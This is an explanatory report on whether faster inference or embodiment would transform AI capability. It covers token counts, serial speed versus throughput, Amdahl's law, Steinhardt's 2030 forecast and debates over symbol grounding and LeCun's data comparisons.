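# Would faster inference or robot bodies transform AI capability? The arguments, the evidence and the limits of extrapolating from token counts

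## What speed, throughput and embodiment mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then run the model for users with those weights unchanged, a stage called inference. Some forecasters expect AI to become far more capable once inference runs much faster, and others expect a similar jump once models control robots and learn from the physical world. Sceptics answer that speed and bodies only multiply abilities a model already has. Much of the disagreement involves quantities that are easy to confuse, starting with the token, the unit used to count a model's output.

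### Tokens and forward passes

That unit is the token, which may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English averages about three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The ratio varies by language, and different models split the same text into different tokens, so two models that both produce 100 tokens a second may not produce words at the same rate.

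Hidden text also complicates the count. Before answering, many current models write out intermediate reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI counts and bills these reasoning tokens as output, so a two-line reply can use thousands of tokens.

A model produces each token with a forward pass. Numbers that represent the text so far pass through the network's layers in turn, and the last layer outputs a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

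A language model reads a prompt in a stage called prefill and writes its answer in a stage called decode. All the prompt's tokens exist before the model starts, so the chips can process them in parallel in a single forward pass, as *FlowSpec* (2025) describes. Each token of the answer depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes, one after another. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) notes that diffusion models are an exception because they refine many tokens together.

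A count that combines input and output tokens can mislead. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2024 record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service, the median coding request had 1,928 prompt tokens and 8 output tokens, and the median conversation had 928 and 41. Hidden reasoning has since made outputs longer in many uses, but the tokens a company reports having "processed" may still be mostly input.

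### Serial speed and throughput

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that a model produces in one stream, where each token depends on those before it. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second across all the streams a system runs at once. If a data centre runs a thousand streams at 50 tokens per second each, its throughput is 50,000 tokens per second, but its serial speed is still 50.

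In that data centre, one stream would need ten minutes to produce a proof that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, with every step building on the last. The other 999 streams could work on other proofs or make their own attempts at this one, but no attempt would finish in under ten minutes, even if the operator added another thousand streams. Making each stream ten times faster would cut the time to one minute.

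The figure of 50 comes from *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum essay written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest chip for machine learning. It estimates that hardware limited large models of that period to about 50 sequential tokens a second in practice, though many requests could share the same passes. That is about eight times the typical human reading speed of 6 tokens a second that Agrawal and colleagues use as a reference. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author adds that speed trades off against quality, because a network with fewer layers runs faster but produces worse text. "Faster inference" therefore has to mean running the same model at a higher serial speed, rather than switching to a smaller, quicker one.

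Throughput and serial speed can conflict. A single stream leaves much of a chip idle during decode, so operators batch requests from many users, as *From Tokens to Layers* explains. Batching raises total throughput, but a system tuned only for that total can leave individual users waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report that throughput gains claimed for several earlier systems often did not appear in practice, because they depended on delays that users would not accept.

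What a user experiences is latency, the time from an input to the model's response or action. For a written answer it has three parts:

latency = time in the queue + time to read the prompt + (output tokens ÷ serial speed)

The last part usually takes up most of the time when a model reasons at length. OpenAI says its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At 50 tokens a second, 300 tokens take six seconds and 30,000 take ten minutes. A model with twice the serial speed of another will still answer later if it generates three times as many tokens.

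### Test-time compute and reasoning effort

Writing more before answering is one form of test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer, with its weights unchanged. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) contrasts test-time compute with the usual way to improve a model, spending more on training.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) divides methods for using extra computation during inference into sequential and parallel. In a sequential method, later computation depends on earlier computation, as in a long chain of reasoning. To lengthen such a chain, the same work uses software that blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and inserts the word "Wait", after which the model continues. Parallel methods run independent attempts and then choose among them, for instance by taking the most common answer. Higher throughput allows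 more parallel attempts, whereas higher serial speed lets a longer chain of reasoning fit into the same time.

If each attempt independently solves a problem with probability q, and a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, N parallel attempts solve it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.01 and N = 100, that is 63 percent, but for q = 0 it is zero however large N is. Real sets of problems have a range of q values, many of them tiny. As a result, once the easy problems are solved, each further one often needs exponentially more computation, according to earlier studies cited in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

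Methods of adding computation also differ in where they get their information. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) classes long reasoning and repeated sampling together as "internal" scaling, because every token in both comes from the same fixed weights and the same prompt. "External" scaling hands the model's work to something outside it, such as a program that runs tests on code, and feeds the result back. The distinction is helpful, but it does not show that internal computation yields nothing new. A mathematical proof also draws out only what its axioms already imply, yet people find proofs hard and useful. External scaling limits the gain from faster inference, since a test suite takes the same time to run however fast the model writes.

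Users mostly encounter test-time compute as a setting called reasoning effort, which makes a model think for more or fewer tokens before it answers or acts. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though the options vary by model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes an equivalent setting that affects all output, including calls to outside tools, and is a signal to the model rather than a strict budget. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of its recent models, Anthropic advises that "high" gives most of the gain in capability, and that "max" is slower and more expensive than the level below it, often for only a small gain. This is a vendor's advice to customers, and other models and tasks may behave differently.

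Effort changes how many tokens a model writes, while serial speed changes how quickly it writes them. Someone with a model that runs ten times faster can get the same answer in a tenth of the time, or wait as long as before for ten times as much reasoning, which could improve the answer.

### Amdahl's law

A model's output is rarely the whole of a job. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process on the time that the whole takes. Let the job last one unit of time, let p be the share of that time which a change speeds up, and let s be the speed-up of that share. The share p shrinks to p/s, the remaining 1 − p stays as it was, and so

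total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A programming agent might spend half its time generating tokens and half waiting for tests to run and people to reply. If the model becomes ten times faster (p = 0.5, s = 10), the agent finishes the job about 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would only make the job twice as fast, because the waiting time would stay the same.

| Share sped up (p) | Model 10× faster | Model 100× faster | Ceiling |
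|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) puts a ceiling of 11 percent on the gain when one of ten values grows without limit. The formula gives the same figure for a job of ten equal parts when one part becomes instantaneous.

The law goes back to Amdahl (1967), in which a computer engineer at IBM defended single fast processors against machines built from many. He observed that data housekeeping took up about 40 percent of executed instructions and seemed to be inherently sequential. He concluded that effort to increase parallel speed would be wasted unless it came with sequential speed of nearly the same magnitude. The paper contained no equation, and the law's formula came later.

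The same limit shows up in teams of language models. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks and varied how many depended on one another. When eighteen of the twenty were independent, larger teams finished sooner, though the speedup was generally smaller than the law allows. When sixteen depended on one another, extra agents brought almost no gain. The experiment varied the number of agents, not their speed. Faster models have an advantage over more copies because they also shorten chains of dependent steps, which can't be divided among agents. Neither speed nor copies can shorten the time spent outside the model.

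*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human thought as the part of AI-assisted work that limits the speedup. In its model, agents take over the routine subtasks, while the novel part still needs a person's judgement. That need is an assumption of the model, and the novel part would shrink if AI systems learned to supply the judgement. The paper also mentions Gustafson's law, a well-known reply to Amdahl. Amdahl's formula holds the job fixed, but people with faster tools often take on more work in the same time, so the extra output can be large even where no single job finishes much sooner.

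### Bodies and robot control

Embodiment means having a physical body that senses the world and acts on it. A robot arm with cameras is embodied, and so is a self-driving car. A chatbot that answers questions about photographs is not, because nothing it does changes what the camera will see next.

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the usual design, as *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one part of the model encodes the images and the instruction, and a second part predicts a short batch of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, say the first five movements of ten, and then switches to a new chunk based on more recent images.

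How latency matters to such a robot depends on its surroundings. If nothing in the scene moves by itself, a slow model only makes the job take longer, as Wen and colleagues point out. If the robot has to pick a bowl off a moving support, the bowl will have moved by the time the model finishes computing. A task whose state keeps changing while the model computes its next action is a real-time task. Some real-time tasks, such as fast video games, don't involve a robot.

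The larger hopes for embodiment concern learning. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. A robot that gets better at folding towels by practising on towels has learned, but transfer occurs only if the practice also helps it with, say, shirts or drawers. General competence is the much broader ability to do many kinds of task well, including unfamiliar ones.

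### What would count as a transformation

In this report, a change transforms capability if it lets a model succeed at kinds of tasks it failed at before. Getting the same results faster or at lower cost may be worth a great deal of money and may change an industry, but it doesn't expand the range of problems the model can solve.

One way to tell speed from capability is to give the slow model as much time as it needs. With the same weights, input and number of tokens, a fast model and a slow one produce work of the same quality, so speed alone doesn't improve the result on a task without a time limit. On a real-time task, though, a faster model can succeed where a slower copy of it fails. The same is true of chess under a clock. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that chess programs of 1997 could match the best humans on consumer hardware, but only with orders of magnitude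 more time to think. A faster chip would have turned their losses into wins without any change to the program.

The other case is a computation so long that nobody would run it. A chain of a billion tokens takes about 230 days at 50 tokens a second and a little over two days at 5,000. If a model could make good use of a chain that long, higher speed would make it practical to solve problems that were previously out of reach. Whether models can do this is an empirical question.

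The argument for speed is that models running many times faster would succeed at kinds of work they now fail at, because they could do far more reasoning before any deadline. The argument for bodies is that acting in the physical world would give models skills, and perhaps general competence, that text does not supply. The argument for speed often relies on inferring more ability from more tokens. Tokens are easy to count and the totals rise quickly, and some forecasters divide them by one person's assumed daily output and call the result human-equivalent workers. The dispute is over whether ability rises with the count. A tenfold increase can come from longer prompts, more users with easy questions, or longer reasoning about hard problems, and the total is the same in each case.

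## The case that faster inference would transform capability

The idea that speed alone could make a mind far more powerful is older than large language models. Its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three ways a mind could surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them: a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster; a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds; and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

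Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation running ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a falling teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

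The example assumes that the system can already do the work. An emulation of someone who can write a thesis has every ability the thesis requires, so speed only changes how long the writing takes. A language model may lack some of those abilities.

Two further claims connect speed with capability. The first is that thinking is the main limit on progress. In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) calls human brain power "arguably" the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. If so, thinking would make up most of the job in Amdahl's law, and speeding it up would speed up nearly everything. The second claim is that a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom holds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three could ultimately carry out the same tasks.

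The guide also explains why extra speed might be more useful than extra people. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

### Four routes from speed to capability

Faster inference could give a model new capabilities in at least four ways, and each depends differently on the model's quality.

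A faster model can do more reasoning before a deadline. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, an analysis of the value of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) points out that a result such as a weather forecast can go from worthless to valuable simply by arriving in time. The extra reasoning helps only if the model's answers keep improving as it uses more tokens.

Faster inference also lets a model try something and check the result more times in the same period. Suppose a programming agent spends nine minutes writing a change and one minute testing it, so it completes 48 cycles in eight hours. If the model becomes ten times faster and the test still takes a minute, it completes about 250. The model can start out fairly weak, because each test gives it new information. But the test has to detect real progress, and the model has to be good enough to learn from a failure, or it will repeat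 the same mistake about five times as often.

Some problems may need years of thought in which each step builds on earlier ones. At 125 times human speed, a year of it would take just under three days. This route is the closest to Bostrom's emulation and requires the most from the model, which must retain what it has established, detect its own errors and keep to the problem throughout a very long chain of reasoning. A model that can no longer do this after a day's worth of thought would reach that point sooner if it ran faster.

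The remaining way faster inference could transform capability is by letting a model react in time to a changing world. Sandberg gives self-driving cars as an example. Planning a trip can take minutes, but driving requires decisions within seconds, and he says computers became fast enough to drive in natural environments in 2006. More speed had made little visible difference until then, and further gains mostly improved how well the cars drove. The model doesn't need to be brilliant, but it must already be able to choose a sensible action from what its sensors show. Sandberg also warns that faster decisions can be worse, because less information arrives in a shorter interval.

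### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, put numbers on these hopes in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). He forecasts how fast GPT2030, his name for a large model in 2030, will run and how much work it will do.

He measures inference speed against human thought, which he puts at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. In April 2023 he and a colleague measured GPT-4 at 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly human speed, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo at 1,641. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, with a range from half to twenty times human speed. He expected larger models to slow inference down and better hardware and software to speed it up, and said he was very uncertain which effect would be larger. The 750 tokens a second that OpenAI advertised for one service in August 2026 is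 90 times human speed by the same measure.

The baseline for human speed, 380 words a minute, comes from a study of inner speech, which runs in clipped fragments. Expanding the fragments into full sentences raised the rate to about 4,200 words a minute. Language models mostly write full sentences, so the higher rate may be the fairer comparison. By that standard, a model at "five times human speed" runs at about half the speed of a person.

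Steinhardt's best-known figure, 1.8 million years of work, measures how much a developer's computing power could do. He starts from GPT-3, a 2020 model. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same computation could run roughly 9 × 10¹¹ passes. At one token per pass and a human thinking speed of 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of non-stop thinking.

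Steinhardt then assumes that the 2030 model will use 33,000 times as much training computation as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training computation between a bigger model and more data, the computation needed for a forward pass grows with the square root of the training computation. The number of passes that the training computation could run therefore also grows with the square root, by a factor of about 180. GPT-3 was four times larger than optimal under this rule, which adds another factor of four. Together these factors raise the estimate to 2.5 million years, which he lowers to 1.8 million because developers may run short of text to train on. His range is 400,000 to 10 million years.

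Steinhardt says 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed would do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. That would take hardware with the throughput of 9 million human-speed copies. Elsewhere in the forecast, he estimates that a developer whose training run lasted 1.2 years would have enough chips to run 1.5 million human-speed copies. The same work would take 1.2 years on those chips however fast each copy ran, because a higher serial speed doesn't add throughput.

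### Trading throughput for speed

Steinhardt's most important claim for the argument about speed is that developers can make each stream run k² times faster by accepting a k-fold cut in throughput. He derived this in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022).

A forward pass consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, one after another. Engineers can cut each matrix into square blocks and put each block on its own chip. If they make the blocks k times smaller along each side and process k times fewer streams together, each chip has 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do. But each chip also spends more of its time moving data and computes at only 1/k of its full rate, so it finishes in 1/k² of the time.

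The smaller blocks need k² times as many chips to serve 1/k as many streams. The same hardware therefore runs 1/k³ as many streams, each k² times faster, so total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model that started at five times human speed runs 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed, and total output drops to a fifth.

Steinhardt expects that throughput can be traded for speed-ups of at least 100 times before delays in memory and networks dominate. Actual chips can do much worse. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on NVIDIA* describes one configuration in which a tenfold gain in speed per user cut throughput about thirtyfold, where the formula would predict about threefold.

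The forecast also contains a mistake, which Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, found. Steinhardt writes that 360,000 copies, a fifth of the original number, could run at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. A fifth of the copies running 25 times faster than before would produce five times as much, but trading copies for speed should reduce total output. By his own formula, speeding up the copies that much would cut their number from 1.8 million to 14,400, which is still nearly five times the 3,000 mathematicians he counts in the United States.

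Steinhardt calls the model a "sped-up worker" whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's. He names three obstacles to using it: tasks it does badly, experiments that take time and money, and a limited ability to work alone. Models in 2023 could reason for only a few thousand tokens before they got stuck, though reasoning models have since gone well past that. He guessed that even the 2030 model would need a reset or outside feedback after several human-equivalent days. If that means three eight-hour days, a model at five times human speed would need help about every five hours, and one at 125 times would need it about every twelve minutes.

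He therefore expected the largest effects where a model has the right skills, can get data quickly, and either receives automatic feedback or can split the work into reliable pieces. Mathematics meets these conditions because it needs no laboratory and a proof can settle whether a theorem holds. He expected parts of machine-learning research to meet them too.

### Serial thought and AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks the k-squared trade is a very big deal if true. The trade would speed up chains of dependent steps, which extra copies can't shorten, and he thinks the tasks that matter most when AI systems are improving AI often depend on such chains. On those tasks, the systems would think more than a hundred times faster than people. He said he would like others to examine this claim.

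Kokotajlo knows Amdahl's law and doesn't predict unlimited acceleration. He defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI research advances at least ten times faster than it does now, and he expects one even with the slowest parts of the process holding research back. His estimate covers more than speed. If AI systems think 100 times faster than researchers and nothing else changes, research goes ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 91 percent of the time research requires today. A system that also chose better experiments, and so needed fewer of them, could produce the same speedup even if thinking took up a smaller share of that time.

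His view also depends on models being able to think for a long time without going wrong. In a comment on Steinhardt's forecast, he predicted that once a model can reliably do the equivalent of a day's work on many kinds of task, it will quickly learn to continue for weeks, months and years. Another reader doubted this, arguing that people on long projects check in with a manager mainly because their idea of what is wanted drifts from the manager's, and that a model's might drift in the same way however capable it was. If so, longer reasoning wouldn't remove the need for someone to answer the model's questions.

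Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could absorb information and act at roughly "10x-100x human speed". The AI he described would also have very high ability, so his view is weak support for the claim that speed alone would be enough to transform capability.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard version. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With the faster model, the company expects them to run several rounds within a working day. A team could then use the morning's results to design the afternoon's experiment, and so complete more cycles of trying and checking.

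OpenAI sells the service, and it gives no count of experiments and no comparison with teams that used the standard speed. A faster model could finish an overnight experiment by lunchtime if the agent spends most of that time generating tokens, but faster inference won't shorten a training run that occupies other chips for eight hours.

Chip makers have an even more direct interest in the argument. *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026), from Cerebras, which builds the hardware behind OpenAI's service, argues that speed now decides who leads in AI. AI companies use their own coding models to build the next ones, it says, so all else equal, the company with the fastest inference finishes first. It also points out that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster. The price is good evidence that some customers will pay a lot to save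 time, but it doesn't show whether they got results that the slower version couldn't have given them.

In Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), an OpenAI researcher reports that tasks now finish before he can switch to something else, and that this makes him much more productive. The claim is plausible and the benefit is real, but the seller chose this testimonial, and it concerns the researcher's attention more than the model's ability.

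### Much faster without being much smarter

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI systems may end up much faster than people even if they never become much smarter, because nothing in physics limits them to the speed of human thought. He starts from a program that a language model wrote in about 1.5 seconds and lists ways to cut the time: shorter reasoning, smaller models, programming languages designed for models, and chips with one model's weights built into the circuits. He wouldn't be surprised if these together reduced it to 10 milliseconds.

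Several of these steps replace the model with a smaller one, which could make it worse. Gwern suggests using some of the extra speed to improve quality. Ten quick models could each make an attempt and another could pick the best, and he thinks the group could match a model about ten times bigger. This works only if the attempts differ, so he proposes training models for diversity.

His more general point comes from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. A controller's intelligence, its speed, and the power and accuracy of its actions can partly substitute for one another. A crude robot hand can do surprising things if its controller adjusts it every few milliseconds. A robot with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape the opponent's hand is forming. In finance, a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of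 the trades.

Gwern also mentions AlphaStar, an AI system that could beat people at the strategy game StarCraft partly through superhuman control of individual units. Researchers found such wins unsatisfying and tried to limit its speed, but he notes that nobody has to impose that limit outside a game.

These examples are the strongest evidence that speed helps even without better reasoning, but they cover a very narrow range of tasks. The robot wins at rock-paper-scissors because the game requires only a fast look at the opponent's hand. Gwern himself says that a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed, and he doubts that anyone needs complicated programs within milliseconds. His argument is most persuasive for contests in which acting slightly earlier decides the outcome, and much less persuasive for mathematical problems with no urgent deadline.

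### Predictions that could be checked

If this view is right, a faster copy of a model will solve more problems before a deadline than a slower copy with the same weights, and its lead will keep growing as its speed increases. If the lead disappears once both copies have had a few minutes, longer reasoning has stopped improving the results.

Kokotajlo's argument about serial thought implies that if one fast stream and many slow streams have the same total number of tokens and the same amount of time, the fast stream should do better on problems with long chains of dependent steps. It should have little or no advantage where independent attempts work just as well. Testing this would be especially informative, because if only the total number of tokens mattered, the two would tie on both kinds of problem.

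If this case is right, tasks that need quick reactions should have a threshold like the one Sandberg describes for cars. Once latency falls far enough, a model that was failing a real-time task should succeed at it with no change to its weights. If the model fails even when the task pauses for each action, it lacks the skill and more speed won't help.

A randomized trial could test OpenAI's account of its research teams. Some teams would get the fast service and others the standard one, with the same model and the same budget for experiments. If the account is right, the fast teams should complete more rounds of experiments and reach better results by a fixed date. More rounds without better results would mean the number of experiments wasn't limiting their progress.

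Steinhardt gave even odds that, on five theorems drawn at random from a combinatorics journal, the 2030 model would prove more than the median member of one university's mathematics faculty and prove them faster. Proving more theorems would mostly reflect the model's ability. To measure how much speed contributed, one would have to run the same model more slowly and see which proofs it still finished in time.

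## The case that a body would transform capability

Running a model faster gives it more chances to use the abilities it has. People who want to put AI into robots usually think it lacks some abilities that text can't supply, but they make three different claims. The necessity claim is that general intelligence can't arise without a body. The data claim is that a body supplies training data that text lacks. The access claim is that an intelligence that already exists needs arms or wheels to do physical work.

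Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company connects a language model to a forklift, and the model moves pallets all day with its weights unchanged. It now does work that it couldn't do before, so the access claim holds, even if the model was already generally intelligent and learned nothing from the work.

If robots in a playroom recorded what happened when they pushed, dropped and stacked things, and a model trained on the recordings predicted how objects behave better than any model trained on text, the data claim would be true. The necessity claim would still be false if another model reached general competence more slowly without such recordings. The access claim would be false if the robots stayed too clumsy for useful work.

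The claim that a body is necessary could be true on its own if a body provides motivation rather than information. Perhaps a system needs something to lose, such as a body it has to keep working, before it cares whether its beliefs are true. It could then need a body even if books contained every fact it needed and the body was useless for work.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The best-known argument for the necessity claim began with what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called, in 1990, the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines it as the problem of how an AI system's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Harnad gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols, never to the things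 they refer to, such as a horse or a tree.

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains it, a system first learns to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories, whose names become its elementary symbols. It can then combine those symbols to build the rest of its language. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a description. So even on his account, only a base vocabulary has to be learned through the senses. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a paper about ChatGPT, he calls sensory grounding direct and verbal grounding indirect.

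Harnad's argument may not apply to language models, because he was writing about symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models learn from examples, and many now train on images as well. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) goes further and calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed, because it assumes a ready-made system of symbols that somebody must then attach to the world.

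Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, thinks language models still have the grounding problem. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that a language model has to infer what words mean from their relations to each other, which leaves it prone to misinterpretation. He may be right about meaning, but the argument for a body concerns ability. If a proof passes a reliable check, it's valid whether or not its symbols meant anything to the system that wrote it. Tests can find the mistakes that missing grounding does cause. And a camera might be enough to ground the word "zebra", without a robot body.

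Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, doubted that a machine needed an internal symbolic model. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that engineers should build simple but complete creatures that sense and act in the real world, then add abilities in layers. One layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. The robot needs no detailed map because it can look again. Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, then very little time to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple for a machine that could already move around and react.

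Language models have reversed the evolutionary order, in which movement came before language. They converse and write programs without ever having had to navigate a physical space. A defender of Brooks can answer that they learned from text written by people with bodies, and so started from the end product of that evolution. This is a good answer, but it means accepting that a machine can acquire a great deal second-hand. The argument that a body is necessary then rests on the narrower claim that some abilities can't be learned from text.

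*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) makes the stronger claim that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as the ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks. A language model's weights don't change with experience, and the paper argues that such a model can't properly care about the truth. In its view, an agent that had to act in the world and keep itself going would learn the value of being right.

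Paolo and colleagues' main experimental evidence is about kittens. In 1963, Held and Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten could move it, and the other was carried along and saw the same things. According to Paolo and colleagues, only the active kitten's vision developed normally. That's good evidence that seeing isn't enough for an animal to learn to use its eyes, but much weaker evidence about mathematics or law, which the experiment didn't test. The paper also notes that every known intelligence has a body. But every known intelligence also evolved, and evolution only works on living things, so we can't tell from this whether intelligence requires a body or evolution just happened to supply one.

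The most serious problem with Paolo and colleagues' paper is how broadly it defines a body. They count anything that can perceive, interact with and learn from its environment as embodied, including an intelligent router in a telecommunications network. They even consider the systems that recommend posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are. By that definition, a programming agent that ran tests and kept learning from the results would be embodied without any robot. They could reply that their argument was always about interaction and continual learning, and that a robot body is only one way to get them. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the argument for robots in particular.

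Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, writes in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that a truly general intelligence must be able to solve problems in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. He thinks that these problems can't be turned into manipulating symbols, and that joining a text model to image and action models won't produce the understanding they require.

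Spiegel gives the example "The fridge is in the apple." People reject this sentence because they know how big fridges and apples are. A model that had never perceived either could reject it with no idea of size, by learning from a huge amount of text a grammatical rule about which nouns can be "in" which others. He conjectures that language models work largely like this.

The best evidence against him comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. The network seemed to have built a model of the board without being shown one. Spiegel answers that a list of Othello moves fixes the position of every piece, whereas no description fixes the state of a kitchen. People can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. He adds that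 the network had also learned rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as treating one square as empty unless the move to it came before the move to another square.

The Othello result doesn't show that text contains a full model of the physical world, and Spiegel's reply leaves open the possibility that rules of thumb work in many cases. The two views differ over unfamiliar cases, where real understanding should keep working after shallow rules fail. Experiments are needed to find out whether models with physical training do better on such cases.

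Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. If AGI includes untying knots, a system without hands fails by definition, however well it reasons. The researchers Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, whom Hannas and colleagues quote, say embodiment is either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. Only the first claim implies that a model without a body will do badly at work on a computer.

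### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument that text lacks essential data. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared the bytes in a language model's training text with the bytes that reach a child's brain through the eyes. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gives the figures:

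text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By the age of four, the child has received about 58 times as much data as the text contains, which LeCun rounds to 50. The eyes deliver 20 million bytes a second, so they match the text's total in about 280 hours. A person reading eight hours a day would need some 170,000 years to read the text. The arithmetic is correct, given the inputs.

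The inputs to the comparison are less certain. LeCun repeated it at a conference in Paris in 2026, and The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he put both totals at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which eliminates the child's earlier fifty-fold lead. His estimate for the text had risen about fivefold, and his estimate for the child had fallen to less than a tenth of what it had been. Over the same 16,000 hours, the child's new total works out at a little under one byte a second for each nerve fibre, where he had earlier assumed ten.

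Changing the unit can reverse the ranking. *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, which it calls a ludicrously high estimate, and gets 105 million words in four years. LeCun's 10¹³ tokens are about 7.5 trillion words.

| What one counts | Child by age four | Language model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, LeCun in 2024 | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, 58 times |
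| Bytes, LeCun in 2026 | about 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ | About equal |
| Words | at most 1.05 × 10⁸ | 7.5 × 10¹² | Model, 71,000 times |

Byte counts also measure how much data arrives, which can be very different from how much there is to learn from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is what it saw in the second before. Text is less repetitive, and its writers have usually already selected what matters. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the interviewer raised this objection, and LeCun replied that language is only a very approximate description of what people perceive and imagine. He said that when someone pictures a water bottle turned on its side, the thinking has nothing to do with language.

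*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records his separate answer about repetition, which is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a model hides part of its input and predicts it from the rest. Perfectly compressed data would look random, with nothing left to predict. The point is sound, but the byte count is still a poor measure of learning, because an hour of staring at a wall adds 72 billion bytes by the 2024 figures and teaches a child very little.

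LeCun's own research shows the same difficulty. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that he gave up on training systems to predict video pixel by pixel because too much of the detail is unpredictable. His alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract description of a scene that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and makes its predictions there. If a bottle falls, the system should predict that it will hit the floor and ignore the path of each drop. Much of the child's 10¹⁵ bytes must be the kind of detail JEPA is designed to discard.

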